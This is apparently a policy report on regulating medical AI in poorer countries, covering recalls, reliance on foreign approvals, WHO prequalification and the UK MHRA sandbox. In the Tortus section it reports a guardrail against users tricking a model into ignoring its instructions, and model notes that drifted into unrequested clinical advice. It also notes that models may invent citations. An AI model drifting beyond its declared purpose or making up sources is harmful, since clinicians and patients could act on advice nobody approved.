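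*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 cleared AI devices against the FDA's recall database. Sixty devices, or 6.3%, had a total of 182 recalls, most commonly because of an error in diagnosis or measurement. About double the rate that earlier researchers reported for 510(k) devices in general, 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times higher for devices without reported clinical validation, and 5.9 times higher for devices from publicly traded companies. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push listed companies to launch early. Those companies may also sell more units, so more users could notice a fault.

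A follow-up, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), makes the link between recalls and missing evidence look weaker. Among the 903 devices it covered, makers had recalled 7.8% of those without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for other features, the estimated chance of a recall within a year for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost entirely. Hardware mattered more, since makers had recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with a device and 2.1% of standalone software.

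Recall counts also depend on whether someone notices a fault and whether the maker has a duty to report it. A country with no reporting system will record no recalls, however bad its software is. The American figures are therefore partly a sign that post-market surveillance works, and a ministry should not take a lack of recalls in its own records as evidence that its software is safe.

Clearance is also little evidence that a tool helps patients. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to registered trials, and only three to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Their method misses unregistered studies and makers' private data, so the true number is probably higher. Even so, a ministry that insists on American clearance gets some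 assurance that a tool does what its maker describes, but very little that using it helps.

### Where nobody reviews the tool

Unclear rules can cause both harms at once. Mateen and colleagues write that the lack of clear rules deters some developers from bringing products to poorer countries, while elsewhere tools spread widely without adequate quality assurance or oversight. The developers who stay away may well be the careful ones, who want to know the rules before they release anything. If so, a country without clear rules is left with a worse selection of products than a country with strict rules.

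Regulatory arbitrage is the deliberate version, in which a company picks a country because its rules are light. Xu argues in *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026) that differences between national rules create the conditions for it, especially for diagnostic AI in poorer countries, but gives no documented case. Motives are also hard to prove. A company that tests its tuberculosis software in a country with a weak regulator may have chosen that country because tuberculosis is common there.

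There is better evidence for a milder practice. Abulibdeh and colleagues describe American clearance as a "de facto passport" that makers use to sell in countries with less developed regulators, often without local validation. They cite IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments and agreed with local clinicians in 12% of stomach cancer cases in a Chinese study and 33% of cases in Denmark. The disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong, since treatment practice differs between countries, but a hospital would want to know about it before buying.

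Some people in global health see light regulation as an advantage. Peter Sands heads the Global Fund, a large funder of tuberculosis programmes. He expects poorer countries to adopt AI faster than richer ones, where regulation is heavier and AI threatens more jobs (Cullinan, 2026, *Gates and OpenAI Team Up to Pilot AI Solutions to African Healthcare Problems*).

Rwanda lost a digital health service in 2023 when its British parent company, Babylon Health, collapsed, a risk no accuracy test would have caught. The service, Babyl, offered consultations by mobile phone, mainly with Rwandan nurses and doctors, and had more than two million registered users. The government had signed a ten-year agreement with it in 2020. The closure harmed patients who relied on Babyl much as refusing the service would have, but it came suddenly and after clinics had adjusted to the service. Approval names a responsible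 manufacturer, but that is little use once the manufacturer is bankrupt. A purchase contract can do more, for instance by requiring notice, the handover of patient records and enough money to keep the service running while the ministry finds a replacement.

### The case for access

*A perspective on AI implementation in medical imaging in LMICs* (Marey, Ambrozaite and colleagues, 2025) reports that Tanzania had 60 radiologists for more than 58 million people, and Pakistan had one for every 500,000. Tanzania's figure works out to almost a million people per radiologist. Xtalks' *Gates Foundation and OpenAI Back $50M Healthcare AI Initiative in Africa* reports that sub-Saharan Africa is short of more than five million health workers of all kinds.

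Comparing software with a radiologist is misleading where nobody would otherwise read the X-ray. The Global Fund worked with Chad's government to send mobile clinics into camps that hold over a million Sudanese refugees. There were no radiologists, and Sands told the World Economic Forum that there was no alternative to AI for reading the images. The Fund has put $170 million into AI tuberculosis screening over four years. Requiring a full local review before the first X-ray in Chad would have left people with undetected tuberculosis infecting others in a crowded camp.

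The size of the benefit is less certain than the shortage suggests. Bilal Mateen, then chief AI officer of the health organisation PATH, wrote in *Can AI improve health care delivery in Africa?* (2024) that only one of the few published African trials of AI diagnosis had assessed cost-effectiveness. That trial found that using computers to read chest X-rays for tuberculosis was not cost-effective, judged by the deaths it prevented. Imaging software also needs scans, but Marey and colleagues report only 0.3 MRI machines per million people in sub-Saharan Africa in 2021, and none in 11 countries. Sands warned that many clinics lack internet access and some lack electricity. Before a ministry counts refusal as a harm, it should check that clinics could have used the tool and treated the patients it identified.

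### The programme for 1,000 African clinics

In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced Horizon 1000, a partnership to bring AI into African primary care. They promised $50 million in funding, technology and technical support, and aim to reach 1,000 clinics and the communities around them by 2028. That averages $50,000 per clinic. The programme starts in Rwanda and is then due to move to Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria.

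Africanews reported that Rwanda planned to test the technology in more than 50 clinics, with the stated aim of supporting clinical judgement rather than replacing it. The country's technology minister, Paula Ingabire, also wants decision-support tools for its more than 60,000 community health workers. Malaria accounts for about 70% of their cases. Language is a known weak point. Audace Niyonkuru, head of the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda, said that tools that do not work in Kinyarwanda would seriously hinder effective care.

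These accounts date from the launch, so they don't show how many clinics had working tools by late 2026 or whether any regulator had assessed them. Neither Cullinan nor Africanews names a product, a version or a regulator. Rwanda's agency is at level 3 for medicines, but no agency in sub-Saharan Africa had reached that level for devices when the programme began. A ministry that joins should ask about each tool separately, because the tools vary widely. Software that books appointments is unlikely to be a medical device, but software that tells a health worker whether a feverish child probably has malaria almost certainly is.

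Adegoke (2026) points out in *Gates Foundation and OpenAI launch $50M AI health program in Africa* that the launch came about a year after the Trump administration shut down USAID, the American aid agency. A health ministry that has just lost American aid needs a new donor more, so it has less room to refuse the program or set conditions.

### How chatbots escape approval and sandboxes

A person with chest pain can describe it to a general chatbot and get an answer that closely resembles triage. Device law usually does not cover this use, because the maker has declared no medical purpose. A sandbox does not help either, because it begins only when a developer applies with a product and agrees to limits on the test. The maker of a chatbot already on millions of phones has no reason to apply, and the regulator could not cap the number of patients using it.

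A company can build a clinic product with a declared medical purpose on the same model as another company's free tool. The regulator may then spend months assessing the clinic product while the clinic's patients use the free tool.

American guidance separately exempts some decision-support software for professionals if, among other things, the professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation and does not have to rely mainly on the software. Xu argues that language models cannot meet this test. A model's explanation of its advice is more generated text and need not reflect how it reached the answer. Its citations may be invented or may not support the claim, and its confident wording hides how uncertain the answer is.

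Xu illustrates this with an invented patient who is 82, weighs 58 kg and has poor kidney function. The software recommends the full dose of a blood thinner and makes up a guideline to justify it, and the patient has a severe bleed. A doctor could catch this error by checking the drug's label, without knowing how the model produced the dose. The label calls for the lower dose when a patient meets two of three criteria on age, weight and kidney function, and this patient meets all three. Xu's argument is much stronger for users who lack the time or training to check. A community health worker who asks the software for help because no doctor is available cannot do the independent review that the exemption relies on. Trials in real clinics, such as those at Penda Health in Kenya, can show how often staff catch these errors, but not who is liable when they miss them.

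Some chatbots could come back under device law because of how they are marketed. Bill Gates said at the launch that people in Africa should have a free "health advisor". A maker that described its product this way would come close to declaring a medical purpose, and a regulator could ask it for evidence, though enforcing that request against a foreign company is difficult. A ministry has more direct control over its own clinics, where it can decide which chatbots staff may use for patient care and on what terms.

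### Comparing the two errors

The harm from using an unassessed tool, or from delaying it, depends on what care patients would get without it. If a ministry refuses software that reads X-rays in a camp with no radiologist, people there go without screening. If it refuses a sepsis alert for a ward full of doctors, they still check patients for sepsis.

The usual explanation for why regulators may be too cautious is that they are often blamed for harmful tools they allow but seldom for useful ones they keep out, because the patients who would have benefited never learn that the tools existed. This explanation works less well for AI, because the victims of a bad tool can be just as hard to identify. A patient whom the software wrongly cleared looks like any other patient who was diagnosed late.

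A regulator can easily reverse a refusal on paper, but people who went without care in the meantime do not get that time back. More than 100 organisations kept the old Epic model, even though software should be easy to switch off. Removing a tool is even harder once a clinic no longer has the staff who did the work before.

A rough calculation shows how these factors interact. Let *p* be the chance that a tool is useful, *B* the benefit per month if it is, and *H* the harm per month if it isn't. A review takes *L* months and catches a share *c* of the bad tools. Without a review, a bad tool stays in use for *D* months before someone notices and removes it. Reviewing first costs *pBL* in lost benefit and avoids *c*(1 − *p*)*HD* in harm, so it is the better choice when

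*c*(1 − *p*)*HD* > *pBL*.

The calculation assumes that seven in ten tools are useful, the review catches 80% of the bad ones, and *B* is one unit a month.

| Case | Harm per month (*H*) | Review time (*L*) | Time to remove a bad tool (*D*) | Harm avoided by review | Benefit lost to review | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to notice problems | 1 | 6 months | 24 months | 5.8 | 4.2 | Review first |
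| Good monitoring | 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 1.4 | 4.2 | Admit and watch |
| Good monitoring, severe harm | 5 | 6 months | 6 months | 7.2 | 4.2 | Review first |
| Slow to notice, slow to review | 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 5.8 | 16.8 | Admit |

A weak regulator is likely to be slow at both, as in the last row. On these numbers, a 24-month review does more harm than it prevents until the monthly harm from a bad tool reaches almost three times the monthly benefit of a good one. The agency could improve its position by shortening either delay, or by limiting how many patients a new tool reaches until it knows more, which lowers both the harm and the benefit.

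The balance also varies by type of tool.

| Tool and setting | Worse error | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tuberculosis X-ray software where nobody reads the images, with a confirmatory test available | Refusing | People otherwise get no screening, and the second test catches false alarms |
| The same software in place of a working radiologist | Admitting | Patients lose a reader who could spot other lung diseases |
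| Background alert on a well-staffed ward | Admitting, though the harm is modest | Staff are already looking, so waiting costs little, and nobody sees the misses |
| Test or chatbot whose answer patients act on alone | Admitting | No clinician stands between a wrong answer and the patient |
| Dosing advice for staff who cannot check it | Admitting | A single wrong dose can do permanent harm before anyone notices |
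| Appointment booking or forecasts of medicine stocks | Refusing | Staff notice most mistakes and can correct them |

The first two rows concern the same product with the same declared purpose, since WHO's specification covers software that replaces a human reader. A regulator that approves it for the camp has also approved it for the city hospital. The ministry has to distinguish between the two settings itself, through rules on which clinics may use the software and whether a radiologist must still look at the images.

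## Using other regulators' decisions instead of a full local review

An agency can shorten its reviews by using checks that another regulator has already made, which is called reliance. In the five-assessor example, reliance would take about ten days per product, compared with 205 days for the first tool in a sandbox. It is of little use to an agency that cannot find a product or stop its sale, so WHO advises countries with few resources to build those powers first.

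### Basic controls

WHO (2023) added chapters on regulatory pathways and implementation to its model framework for medical devices. The framework starts with basic controls before, during and after a product's launch. Before launch, the law must define a medical device, give an authority the power to act, and require the maker to declare that its product is safe and performs as intended. To sell the product, importers and distributors must register with the authority, and a foreign maker must appoint a local representative, who lists its products and keeps the list up to date. After launch, the authority receives reports of incidents, checks that the maker responds, and can order a recall or stop sales.

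An agency with only these controls would know who made a piece of tuberculosis software, who represents the maker locally and what the maker says the software is for. It could order the representative to withdraw the software, but it would not know whether the software is as accurate as advertised.

WHO puts these controls first because the expanded controls, such as reviewing manufacturers' files and inspecting their sites, have limited value without them. Without a list of sellers, an agency could spend four months reviewing a software file and still not be able to tell whether clinics are running the product it approved or an older version.

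The next step is reliance, for which the law should let the authority use the decisions of trusted regulators or WHO. WHO suggests using the staff time this saves to monitor products in use, which remains the national authority's job. As the authority gains experience, it moves towards assessing products before sale, while still relying on others where that makes sense. WHO also recommends writing the later powers into the first law, even if nobody will use them for years, so that the authority does not have to go back to parliament for each one.

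Even the basic stage is slow. WHO considers three to five years a reasonable transition period for a new device law, and suggests countries may start with voluntary requirements. A ministry offered medical AI next month therefore needs a stopgap. For tools used in public clinics, it can write the same requirements into the purchase contract, including a local representative, incident reports and a right to switch the software off.

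*The Evolving Landscape of Medical Device Regulation* (Hubner, Maloney and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 14 countries in east, central and southern Africa, using literature up to December 2019. About half had no formal process for regulating devices, and only five controlled device imports in general. South Sudan's law required companies to apply for authorisation but gave no further guidance on how to register a device. Some of these countries have strengthened their agencies since.

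In the same review, the strength of a country's regulation correlated strongly with its total national income (0.90) but only weakly with its income per person (0.40). Botswana had the highest income per person in the group but no formal device process. The sample is small, but a plausible explanation is that assessing a device takes as much work in a country of two million people as in one of fifty million. Small countries therefore have the most to gain from reliance, even when they are not poor.

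### Relying on another regulator step by step

An agency that relies on another regulator can study that regulator's report and ask further questions, or it can accept the decision as it stands, which regulators call recognition. Uganda came close to recognition when Hubner and colleagues studied it. Manufacturers had to prove that a device met WHO guidelines or an equivalent quality standard only if it had no licence from the US, the EU, Canada, Japan or Australia.

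WHO's transitional list of 12 device authorities is part of a move away from the older label "stringent regulatory authority" (Eglovitch, 2026, *WHO announces first global list of medical device regulators*). The list is a rough guide for AI because it covers medical devices in general, and WHO has yet to agree the precise scope with each authority. An authority with decades of experience with pacemakers may have assessed very few AI tools. WHO also states that responsibility for using the list lies with the user.

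Suppose a company offers a ministry tuberculosis software with a European certificate. The agency could proceed as follows.

1. Ask the maker for the certificate and the assessment report, and confirm with the issuing body that the certificate is still valid.
2. Compare the software version that the European body assessed with the version on offer.
3. Compare the approved use with the planned use. If the approval is for software that assists a radiologist, it does not cover a clinic that has no radiologist.
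4. Compare the patients and X-ray machines in the maker's studies with local ones, and list the gaps, such as people with HIV.
5. Record the decision and its conditions, for example a local accuracy check, a cap on the number of clinics and a duty to report every update.
6. Follow safety notices from Europe for as long as local clinics use the product.

The assessment report may be hard to get because makers often treat it as confidential. An agency that has only the certificate knows that the product passed an assessment, but cannot carry out steps 3 and 4 properly. If a maker won't share the report, the agency has a good reason to reject the product.

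### What American and European approval leaves unchecked

American 510(k) clearance depends mainly on similarity to an older device and is little evidence that a tool helps patients. The FDA also does not normally ask for results from countries where the maker may later sell the tool.

A European certificate means that a notified body has examined the maker's quality system and technical documentation. For products in the middle risk classes, the body may read the full file for only a sample of a maker's devices, so a certificate can cover software whose file nobody outside the company has read closely. The CE mark alone is weaker evidence, because makers of the lowest-risk devices can apply it themselves. A mark without a notified body's four-digit number usually means only the maker has vouched for the product.

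Some of another regulator's findings apply everywhere, such as a cybersecurity flaw in the software or a missing quality system. Its findings on accuracy may not carry over, because accuracy depends on the images and patients. Zhou and Gattinger (2024), in *The Evolving Regulatory Paradigm of AI in MedTech*, point out that a country relying on American or European approval assumes that the standards, training data and context behind that approval also suit its own patients.

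Their example is a Google tool that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. Google's team screened more than 200,000 people with it and found that it did worse on low-quality images from ordinary clinics, because it was trained on good images taken in controlled settings. Inexperienced operators, dirty lenses and poor lighting can all spoil an image. A reviewer who saw only the results on good images could not have detected the problem.

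Tuberculosis software raises the same difficulty. The three evaluations that WHO reviewed had used different populations and settings, and WHO could not combine their results into one estimate of accuracy, so it published ranges. An agency that relies on a foreign approval should spend most of its own time on local questions, such as whether the country's X-ray machines and patients resemble those in the studies.

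Reliance also steers a country towards products built for richer markets. Hubner and colleagues note that American and European approval can cost too much for non-profits and local developers in Africa. A Rwandan company with a symptom checker in Kinyarwanda has little reason to seek American clearance, so Rwanda's agency would have no foreign decision to rely on.

### WHO prequalification and its two pathways

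WHO created prequalification in the 1980s so that UNICEF, the UN children's agency, would know which vaccines were fit to buy. It later extended the scheme to medicines, diagnostic tests and other products. The list had more than 1,700 entries by the end of 2025, according to WHO's *Prequalification of health products* (2026). Each country still decides whether a listed product can be sold there.

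WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees* describes two pathways for makers. In a full assessment, WHO reviews a complete product file, inspects the manufacturing site and checks the labelling. The abridged assessment includes the same inspection and labelling check but requires a shorter file, because a regulator that WHO recognises has already assessed the product stringently. If that regulator approved a different version, WHO may still accept the shorter file when it finds no substantial difference between the two. In 2026 the full assessment costs the maker $18,700 and the abridged one $8,800, plus $4,400 a year to stay on the list.

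WHO itself relies on other regulators' work in its abridged pathway, and it has done so for tuberculosis before. In December 2024 it prequalified its first tuberculosis diagnostic test, Xpert MTB/RIF Ultra, drawing on a review by Singapore's regulator (MLO, *WHO announces first prequalification of a tuberculosis diagnostic test*, 2024). The full pathway matters more to makers whose only approval comes from a regulator that WHO does not recognise.

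Small agencies may get the most from WHO's joint registration scheme, the Collaborative Registration Procedure. If the maker agrees, WHO sends a participating agency its unredacted assessment and inspection reports. The agency then makes its own decision with far more information than a certificate would give. For AI products, this would solve the problem of getting the report.

Listing can take a long time. WHO planned to require prequalification, in addition to its own recommendation, for certain molecular tuberculosis tests from the start of 2026. It delayed the prequalification requirement by a year because several assessments were still under way, according to WHO's *Public announcement to TB in vitro diagnostics manufacturers*. The prequalification programme met 45 of its 62 performance targets in 2023, according to GHTC's *WHO prequalification process scorecard*.

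### Tuberculosis software, the first AI in the scheme

In 2025 WHO published its first prequalification specification for an AI tool, covering software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis. WHO's 2024 draft requires proof that a regulator has authorised the same version the maker is submitting. The maker must also describe how clinics will run the software, such as on a laptop without internet or through a remote server, and whether power cuts or a poor connection could affect it.

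WHO must endorse a product's performance before the product can enter the prequalification scheme. The six products that WHO approved in June 2025 passed this earlier stage. EATG reports that FIND, a Geneva foundation that works on diagnostics, had tested the software independently and a WHO advisory group had reviewed the results. Prequalification adds checks on the company, the software's documentation and the labelling. Calling one of the six "WHO approved" is therefore accurate, but it does not mean that WHO has prequalified the product.

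WHO does not appear to have prequalified any tuberculosis software by early December 2026. WHO's *Call for Experts* (2026) shows that it was still recruiting outside reviewers for the pilot in April 2026, including people who could assess AI. It wanted at least ten years' experience and offered $350 to $500 a day. If WHO has to search worldwide for these reviewers, a small agency is unlikely to find enough of them to review AI without outside help.

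Buyers have started their own checks. In July 2026 the Global Drug Facility, which supplies tuberculosis programmes, invited software makers to qualify by the end of the year by meeting its quality requirements, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). A ministry that buys through the facility will benefit from this screening, but it will not stop a private hospital from buying a product that failed.

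### Does a one-off listing suit software?

Mateen and colleagues argue that prequalification works well for medicines and vaccines because these products stay the same and act on biology that people largely share. An AI tool's accuracy varies with the data it receives and the conditions of use. A good validation study is therefore weaker evidence of performance in another country than a good drug trial, and prequalifying a tool based on a validation study may give false assurance.

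Change control plans cause a further problem, because after a permitted update the software in a country's clinics may differ from the version that WHO listed. A regulator with sensible rules on updates could then be at odds with the list, which, according to the paper, could discourage agencies from adopting such rules at all.

They also criticise the tuberculosis specification. They consider its method for choosing the number of test cases outdated, and they object to leaving out clinical benefit when the cost-effectiveness of this software is in dispute. They question what a WHO listing adds, since other regulators have already approved many such products.

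The criticism about updates is well founded, since all three products behind WHO's 2021 recommendation had newer versions by June 2025. But the listing is less static than the criticism implies. WHO charges $3,300 to assess a change to a listed product, and under its draft specification it audits makers and can remove products. These tools were designed for products that rarely change. If WHO assessed four updates to one program in a year, the maker would pay $17,600, including the $4,400 annual fee, which is almost as much as the original full assessment. Small companies might update less often as a result, even when an update would fix a fault.

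None of this would reveal a fall in accuracy at a clinic that has bought a new X-ray machine, because the software itself has not changed. The paper's argument is most convincing on this point, but its claim that meeting the clinical evidence requirement "isn't even a useful litmus test" goes too far. Software that does badly on a carefully chosen set of X-rays is unlikely to do well in a busy rural clinic, so the test can weed out poor products even though a pass guarantees little.

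They propose a minimum monitoring standard for any country that wants to rely on a WHO listing. WHO set a precedent with vaccines by accepting applications only from makers in countries with a functioning regulator. For AI, the requirement would fall on the country where patients will use the product, since problems will appear there. But the countries that most need the listing are the least likely to meet the standard. Requiring maturity level 3 for devices would have excluded all of sub-Saharan Africa when the paper came out. A more realistic standard would be WHO's basic controls, plus a record of which version each clinic is running.

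The paper's more ambitious proposal concerns generative AI, the kind behind chatbots. A company would give WHO a confidential file on its model's design, training data and development, as vaccine companies already do with regulators for some ingredients. WHO would audit the file and might run its own tests. Once at least one country had validated the product locally, WHO would issue a digital certificate tied to that exact version. Another country could check that it had the certified version and then run only a bridging study, a smaller study of whether the earlier results hold for its own patients.

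The certificate could use a cryptographic hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes whenever the file does. This works well for software on a clinic's own computer. When the model runs on a company's server, the clinic cannot compute the hash and has to trust the company about which version is running. Even a harmless bug fix would change the hash, so somebody would have to decide which changes need a new certificate. A ministry can use part of this idea without waiting for WHO by naming the version in its purchase contract and requiring the supplier to ask before changing it.

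The paper also favours spending scarce money on the African Medicines Agency and national regulators rather than on a full WHO programme for AI. It lists that agency among its affiliations, so its authors have a stake in the outcome. The argument still has force, because regional staff would keep building skills that a WHO listing cannot give them. WHO's advantage is that its scheme already exists and buyers trust it.

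### Whether any check beats none

Despite these objections, a foreign approval or a WHO listing is generally better than nothing for a country where nobody reviews medical AI. An approved product has a known maker, a documented version and a regulator somewhere that can order a recall. Requiring approval or listing rules out some of the worst products, such as software from a company that cannot show any test results.

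The reply fails when the approval leads a ministry to skip a check it would otherwise have made. Laredo bought its useless antibody tests while an official American list was making such products seem credible. Suppose a programme screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have tuberculosis, with software that detects 90 of them. If the specificity is 90%, as in the foreign studies, 990 healthy people also need a confirmatory test. If it is 70% in local clinics, 2,970 do. The programme would then need 3,060 tests instead of the 1,080 it had budgeted for, and could run out before screening half the population.

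A check on local X-rays before the wider launch would have exposed the gap. The ministry has more staff available for such a check because it did not review the software's code and quality system itself. It should accept another regulator's assessment of those, but wait for local results before judging the software's accuracy.

### Comparing the routes

The staff days for reliance and the sandbox come from the five-assessor example. The other entries are rough judgements for an agency of that size.

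| Route | Staff needed | Evidence gained | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | A few people for registration and complaints | Who sells what, and which incidents clinics report | Three to five years to phase in, then days per product |
| Reliance | About 10 days per product | A foreign assessment, with little on local accuracy | Weeks |
| Prequalification | Perhaps 10 days or fewer per listed product | WHO's assessment and inspection reports, if the maker consents | Weeks after listing, but listing itself may be slow |
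| Conditional approval | An initial review, then staff to pursue missing evidence | Part at the start, the rest by a deadline | Months |
| Sandbox | About 205 days for one tool in the first year | How the tool performs in local clinics | A year or more with preparation |
| Refusal | Almost none to decide, more to enforce | None | Immediate |

The routes also differ in which of the five jobs of approval they do.

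| Route | Keeps out failures | Checks evidence | Fixes permitted use | Names who is responsible | Monitors and withdraws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic controls | Partly, after harm appears | No | Partly, by recording the maker's stated use | Yes | Yes |
| Reliance | Yes, if sale requires approval | Mostly, except locally | Yes | Only with a local representative | Partly, through foreign notices |
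| Prequalification | Only for buyers who require it | Mostly, except locally | For the listing only | Identifies the maker | Can delist but cannot stop sales |
| Conditional approval | Partly | Partly, then more | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the agency enforces the deadline |
| Sandbox | Only among its participants | Partly, with local data | During the test | During the test | During the test |
| Refusal | Yes, along with good products | No | No | No | No |

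Basic controls and reliance work well together because each covers what the other does badly. The main question they leave open is whether a tool is accurate locally, which a ministry can often test with a validation study, without a sandbox. The case for a sandbox is stronger when there is no foreign decision to rely on, as with the Kinyarwanda symptom checker, or when clinics want to use an approved tool in a way that no regulator has assessed.

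The first table understates the resources needed to refuse a product because it counts only making the decision, not enforcing it. Clinics can sign up for software on a foreign server without telling anyone, so an agency without basic controls may refuse a product and never find out that doctors are using it.

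## Running a sandbox that gives advice but no permission

A validation study tests one product. An agency that also wants to know how well its rules work for medical AI in general can run a sandbox that leaves approval requirements unchanged. Companies bring products that raise questions the rules don't answer. The regulator helps them design tests, then uses the results to write better guidance. A company that finishes still needs formal approval before it can sell its product.

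The MHRA has run the UK's AI Airlock on these lines since spring 2024, and has published detailed reports on the two completed rounds.

### Choosing products that test the rules

The pilot took applications for two weeks in autumn 2024. The Datasphere Initiative's *MHRA* (2026) reports 36, while the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) gives about 40. The MHRA shortlisted nine and chose five, of which four finished. The fifth, software to predict hospital admissions in people with chronic lung disease, dropped out when its maker became insolvent. The second phase, from April 2025, drew 51 applications for seven places, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026).

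To get into the pilot, a product had to offer patients some benefit, be novel and present a regulatory problem. Companies that wanted to do more than join a workshop also needed their own data and test environment. Under these criteria, a sound product that fits the existing rules has little chance of a place, so selection is not evidence that a product is better than its competitors.

Small firms made up about three-quarters of applicants in both rounds. In the second, 68% of applications were for prototypes or products at the pre-clinical stage, and 14% were for products already on the market. Pilot applicants most often wanted to know whether their product was a medical device at all. The MHRA did not have time to address that question in the pilot, but took it up with the first two products below.

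| Product in the second phase | What it does | Main question | Testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tortus | Writes up consultations | When does note-taking become clinical advice? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| Nu & Aegis | Supports and monitors people losing weight | When does wellness support become a medical device? | Workshop only |
| Safe Summarisation | Drafts hospital discharge summaries | How should the maker monitor and update it? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
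| Eye2Gene | Detects genetic eye disease | How can a maker monitor a tool for rare conditions? | Workshop only |
| DeepX AI | Sorts skin lesions by urgency | How can a maker spot worse results on some skin tones? | Workshop only |
| PANProfiler Colorectal | Reads tissue slides for cancer | Which measures of accuracy should count? | Workshop, virtual and real-world |
| Octopath | Reads tissue slides for cancer | How should a regulator judge software that finds more than pathologists do? | Workshop only |

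### What "real-world" testing means

The simplest of the three test settings is simulation, a workshop where regulators, clinicians, lawyers and the company work through invented scenarios without needing to run any software. In virtual testing, the company runs its product on real or synthetic data in a controlled computer environment.

In real-world testing, the company installs the product where staff would use it but keeps its output out of decisions about patients. For the second phase, the MHRA specified that the data must be retrospective or synthetic, and it stresses that the testing is not a clinical investigation. Tuberculosis software, for example, might be tested on a clinic's X-rays from the previous month. The test could show whether the software works on that clinic's images, but not whether patients get treatment sooner.

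The MHRA's main partners are the NHS and the UK's approved bodies, private organisations that do the same job as European notified bodies. The data protection, research ethics and care quality regulators also advise, along with the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which judges whether treatments are worth paying for. The health department provided £1 million for the second phase and £3.6 million over three years from April 2026. The second phase cost the government roughly £140,000 per product, although four of the seven were only included in a workshop. The companies contributed their own staff time and data.

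When the MHRA announced the pilot products in December 2024, it said that selection "does not constitute a regulatory approval". The warning is justified because MHRA staff in the pilot did not check the products as an approver would. They did not review the companies' technical files, some of which did not exist yet, and had no access to the test datasets.

Philips, for example, used a language model to generate 4,000 synthetic radiology reports and test a feature that summarises them. The data used in the test overlapped with the model's training data, and nobody had time to assess the clinical accuracy of the summaries, but Philips still completed the pilot. That is reasonable in an exercise meant to expose gaps in the rules, but a hospital would be wrong to treat completion as a mark of quality.

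### Tortus and the limits of intended purpose

Tortus listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The company and the regulator wanted to find the point at which it stops documenting and starts to influence diagnosis or treatment, which would make it a medical device. They tested two safety mechanisms. The Shell looks for invented content and removes it, and the Context Guardrail is meant to stop users from tricking the model into ignoring its instructions.

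The Shell and the Context Guardrail both worked in virtual testing. On real notes the Shell stayed effective, but the Context Guardrail made no significant difference, because real users were not trying to trick the model. A maker that tests only against invented attacks may therefore build a defence against something that seldom happens and miss the ordinary variation in real use.

Without active guardrails, about 39% of real-world notes contained signs of possible out-of-scope content, such as material that goes beyond documentation. With guardrails, 20% did. The model produced this content although nobody had redesigned Tortus to give clinical advice, so a product can go beyond its intended purpose without any decision by its maker. Disclaimers do not prevent this because they do not change what the model writes.

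The percentages come from the company's own study of a single product, so they are a poor guide to how often other note-taking tools drift. The direction of the result is more informative than its exact size. Even with the guardrails on, one note in five raised the question, and a regulator who had read only the product's declared purpose would not have known.

Tortus also scored 0.989 for precision in real-world testing, so about 1.1% of its output was wrong. If the score counts individual statements, two 45-statement notes would contain about one error in total. Some of the MHRA's expert advisers wanted fewer than one error in 100, though clinicians admitted they could not guarantee this themselves. The experts proposed judging errors by severity as well as frequency, since a misspelled street name and a wrong drug dose count the same in a precision score. A suggested diagnosis can also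 be correct but out of scope, so high precision does not show that the product is behaving as declared.

The weight-loss product raised the same problem without any misbehaviour by the model. Each feature seemed harmless on its own, but workshop participants began to see a medical device when the product combined blood results, a long memory of the user's health and advice tailored to a condition. They gave weight to labels and disclaimers when discussing products in the abstract, but judged concrete scenarios by what the product did. An agency that classifies software from a form may therefore reach a different answer from one that asks for sample outputs, which the maker can easily supply.

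### The discharge summariser

NHS England, which runs England's health service, brought its own product to the second phase. The product, Safe Summarisation, drafts the discharge summary that a hospital sends to a patient's family doctor. An invented or missing drug in that summary could affect treatment for months.

The team planned to monitor the tool continuously through the NHS's shared data platform, using measures including hallucination rates, completeness and groundedness (how far the statements in a summary can be traced to the patient's record). Under a change control plan, a drop below the agreed threshold would block planned updates.

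The MHRA confirmed that using one language model to judge another's output is not sufficient assurance by itself, and that clinicians still have to calibrate the scores. The pilot had already suggested this, since a model may share the errors of the model it marks. This matters for a ministry with few doctors, because a supplier may offer automatic monitoring as a replacement for clinical time the ministry cannot spare.

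A threshold also has to reflect harm. A fall in completeness from 97% to 96% could be statistically detectable across a million summaries and make no difference to patients, while one missing allergy could kill someone and barely change the average.

### Human checking weakens over time

Most of these products rely on a clinician to read and correct the output. Workshop participants warned that this protection weakens as a tool proves accurate, because users trust it more, check it less and become less likely to notice the remaining errors. With Safe Summarisation, this could happen even if the software and instructions stay the same. DeepX AI raised the possibility of a deliberate reduction, in which a maker asks to cut back clinician checks in stages as evidence builds up.

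Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 discharge summaries contain a serious error and doctors catch 90% of them, so 20 faulty summaries reach family doctors. The maker then halves the number of errors to 100, but doctors, impressed by the improvement, now catch only 60%. Family doctors then receive 40 faulty summaries, twice as many as before the software improved.

The argument that checking weakens is stronger than the evidence for it. The second phase's evidence is mainly expert opinion from the workshops, with no measured decline over time. The pilot's evidence is more direct. Newton's Tree, a company that monitors other firms' AI, reviewed 180 reports at two hospitals and found a pattern of over-reliance at one of them. Tiredness, time pressure, distraction and the clinicians' level of experience contributed. This was a small feasibility study based on past records, so it shows that the problem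 occurs, but not how common it is.

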